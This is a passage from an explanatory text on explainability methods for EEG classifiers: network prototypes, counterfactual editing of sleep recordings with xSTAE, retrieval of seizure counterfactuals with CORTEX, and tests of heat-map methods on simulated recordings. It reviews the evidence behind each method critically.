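The methods' results differed in some details. The largest differences in EEG-InvNet's prototypes were at A1 and A2, near the ears, whereas optimising one electrode at a time gave the strongest signals at T3, T4 and T6. EEG-CosNet's filters supported the frontal pattern for healthy recordings and the temporal pattern for pathological ones.

The last check used no classifier. The researchers averaged the strength of the slow frequencies in the training recordings of each class. Healthy recordings had larger amplitudes at the forehead electrodes, and pathological ones at the temples. So the difference is in the data and is not a product of inverting the network. The researchers say they would probably not have made this measurement without the prototypes. A summary by the usual bands could easily have missed the difference, because the 0–4 Hz band combines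 this activity with ordinary slow waves.

The check also refined the hypothesis. The prototypes showed an offset in a particular direction, but the check measured amplitude, which has no direction. It therefore supports a claim about how much slow activity there is, but not about whether healthy people's foreheads have a higher or lower voltage.

Schirrmeister and Ball suggest, as a possible cause, that patients move their eyes less because disease has impaired the control of their eye muscles, but they call for more research before anyone accepts this explanation. Eye movements affect the electrodes on the forehead because the eye has a small voltage between its front and back. Differences in alertness could also change eye movements, and differences in recording equipment could affect very slow signals directly. Electrodes beside the eyes would help to test these explanations. If removing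 the eye signals from the EEG also removed the frontal difference, the classifiers would have learned a difference in behaviour rather than brain activity, though it might still be a useful sign of disease.

This is a good example of treating a synthetic signal as a hypothesis, because the prototype only suggested where to look and the evidence came from held-out recordings and a direct measurement. However, the 75.4% comes from classifiers that could learn only from slow activity, so it does not show that the original network, which reached 85.5%, relied on that activity. The study of sex classification had the same gap, since a theta difference existed in the data but the network may not have used it. Swapping the slow parts of a healthy and a pathological recording, then running both through the original network, would show how much the slow part affects its decisions.

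### Restyling a misclassified sleep recording

Starting from a real recording can resolve some of the ambiguities left by a search from noise. Suppose a classifier requires a 10 Hz rhythm with an amplitude of 2, and the recording contains one with an amplitude of 1. Strengthening the existing rhythm adds a wave of amplitude 1, while replacing it with a rhythm in the opposite phase would take a change of amplitude 3. A method that keeps the edit small therefore keeps the phase that the person's brain produced. If the recording contains no such rhythm, every phase requires a change of the same size, and the choice is arbitrary again.

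*xSTAE* (2025) describes a system that edits recordings a sleep-stage classifier has mislabelled, so that the classifier is likely to give the correct stage. An expert can then see what the classifier had missed. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, makes the edits. Its training balances similarity to the original recording against the classifier's error for the intended stage, much like the counterfactual objective for photographs. But the autoencoder is trained only once, and then edits any recording in a single pass instead of needing a new search for each one.

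According to MANOLO (2025), the European project behind the work, the team trained one autoencoder per sleep stage and used recordings from headbands worn during sleep. The project reports that the edited signals strengthened features that experts use to recognise each stage and that had been weak in the original. It also reports that the classifier was much more likely to label the edited signals correctly, but it gives no figures for either result.

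The training aims for the second result, so that result mainly confirms that the training worked. The comparison with expert features is more informative, because the classifier could have responded to faint changes that no expert would recognise. Still, one autoencoder edits every recording for its stage, and it may edit them all in a similar way. If it always adds two features together, an expert cannot tell which of them affected the classification. Adding each feature to the original recording by itself would separate their effects.

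xSTAE also requires the correct label. It is useful for studying known errors, and much less so for a new recording whose sleep stage nobody has determined.

### Retrieving a seizure counterfactual

CORTEX searches existing recordings for an explanation instead of generating a signal. Zannotti, Prenkaj and colleagues designed it for classifiers that decide whether an EEG contains a seizure (*COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations*, 2026). It treats the recording as a graph that changes over time, retrieves relevant earlier examples, and filters them by how much their structure differs, how far apart they are in time, and how robust the result is.

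Retrieving real recordings avoids the main problem with optimised EEG signals, which is that they can falsely combine two patients' rhythms and still look normal. A real recording cannot contain such a combination. Zannotti and colleagues report zero implausibility on clinical seizure data and attribute their results to the design. The zero implausibility is unsurprising, since the method retrieves past examples.

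They also report 3.73 times the validity and 6.32 times the fidelity of the best existing methods. Validity usually means the share of counterfactuals that get the other label. If it does here, it cannot exceed 100%, so the existing methods reached at most about 27%. A large ratio can therefore reflect weak competitors as well as a strong new method.

Retrieval has its own drawbacks. Suppose an EEG during a seizure has fast activity over the left temple, and the closest earlier example without a seizure lacks it. The two will also differ in background rhythms, muscle activity and many other ways, and any of these differences could have changed the label, as with the edited photograph of a jay. The method can also return only examples from its collection, which may contain nothing close to an unusual patient's recording.

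*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) shows a similar conflict between small and realistic changes in its comparison of several methods on heart recordings. An older method, Glacier, made subtle changes but failed to produce the main pattern of the target class. The new method reproduced that pattern but made a larger edit. Viewers can judge such a result by eye because heartbeats have a familiar shape. With EEG they often have no such standard, so they might not notice which parts of an edit were unnecessary.

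### Testing explanations on simulated recordings

With real EEG, nobody knows exactly which features a classifier should have found. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, therefore simulated recordings in which they had planted the differences between classes. They placed sources inside a model of the head, calculated the voltages at 62 electrodes, and added five levels of noise. Separate networks then learned three tasks:

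- *Timing:* four classes of brief waves that differed in latency, sign or source, such as a positive wave at 60 milliseconds and another at 900.
- *Frequency:* four classes of bursts, each in its own frequency band.
- *Location:* two classes whose sources lay in the left or the right half of the brain.

At the lowest noise level, all three networks were at least 98% accurate. At the highest, accuracy fell to 74% for timing (chance is 25%), 42% for frequency (chance is 25%) and 72% for location (chance is 50%).

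They compared twelve methods that produce heat maps of a recording. For timing and frequency, they measured how much of the heat fell where they had planted the signal. For location, they compared the heat map with the planted pattern on the scalp. They then repeated each explanation after randomising the labels or the network's weights. A heat map that stays nearly the same after randomisation cannot reflect what the network learned.

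Plain gradient maps, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, were the most common choice in the EEG studies that the researchers reviewed. They often found the planted signal but changed little after randomisation. DeepLift performed best overall, and layer-wise relevance propagation came close. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation for a neutral input, here a recording of zeros, and traces the differences back to the input. GradCAM worked well for location but poorly for timing, because it takes its map from a late layer with few time points and stretches it to the length of the recording.

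The location of the planted signal is known, but a network may not use the signal everywhere it appears. In the location task, a network could check only the left side and label everything else "right". A faithful heat map of this network would leave the right side unmarked, and the test would count that as an error.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal did not include activation maximisation, prototypes or counterfactuals in their comparison, so their rankings are not evidence about whether synthesised signals are reliable. Their measures could not be applied directly to such signals either, since a signal made from noise has no planted region for the heat to fall in. The two researchers note that many EEG studies have used activation maximisation, and suggest that once heat maps have identified the relevant electrodes and times, it could help find which frequencies matter there.

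The randomisation test would also work for EEG classifiers. A researcher could use the same regulariser to optimise a signal for a network trained on shuffled labels. If the signal's spectrum resembled that of the original result, the regulariser or the general character of EEG would explain the spectrum better than the class would. This would be a useful check on the smooth, natural-looking spectra that Truong and colleagues obtained from first-layer filters.

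Simulation could also test for blends, which are hard to detect in real EEG. The researcher would take the two waves from the previous section's example, an early one at the front of the head and a later one at the back, and add each to a different half of the recordings in one class, so that no recording contains both. Any optimised signal, prototype or edited recording that contained both waves would then certainly be a hybrid. The researcher could also vary how often the two waves occur together, to find out how rare the combination has to be before each method stops producing it.
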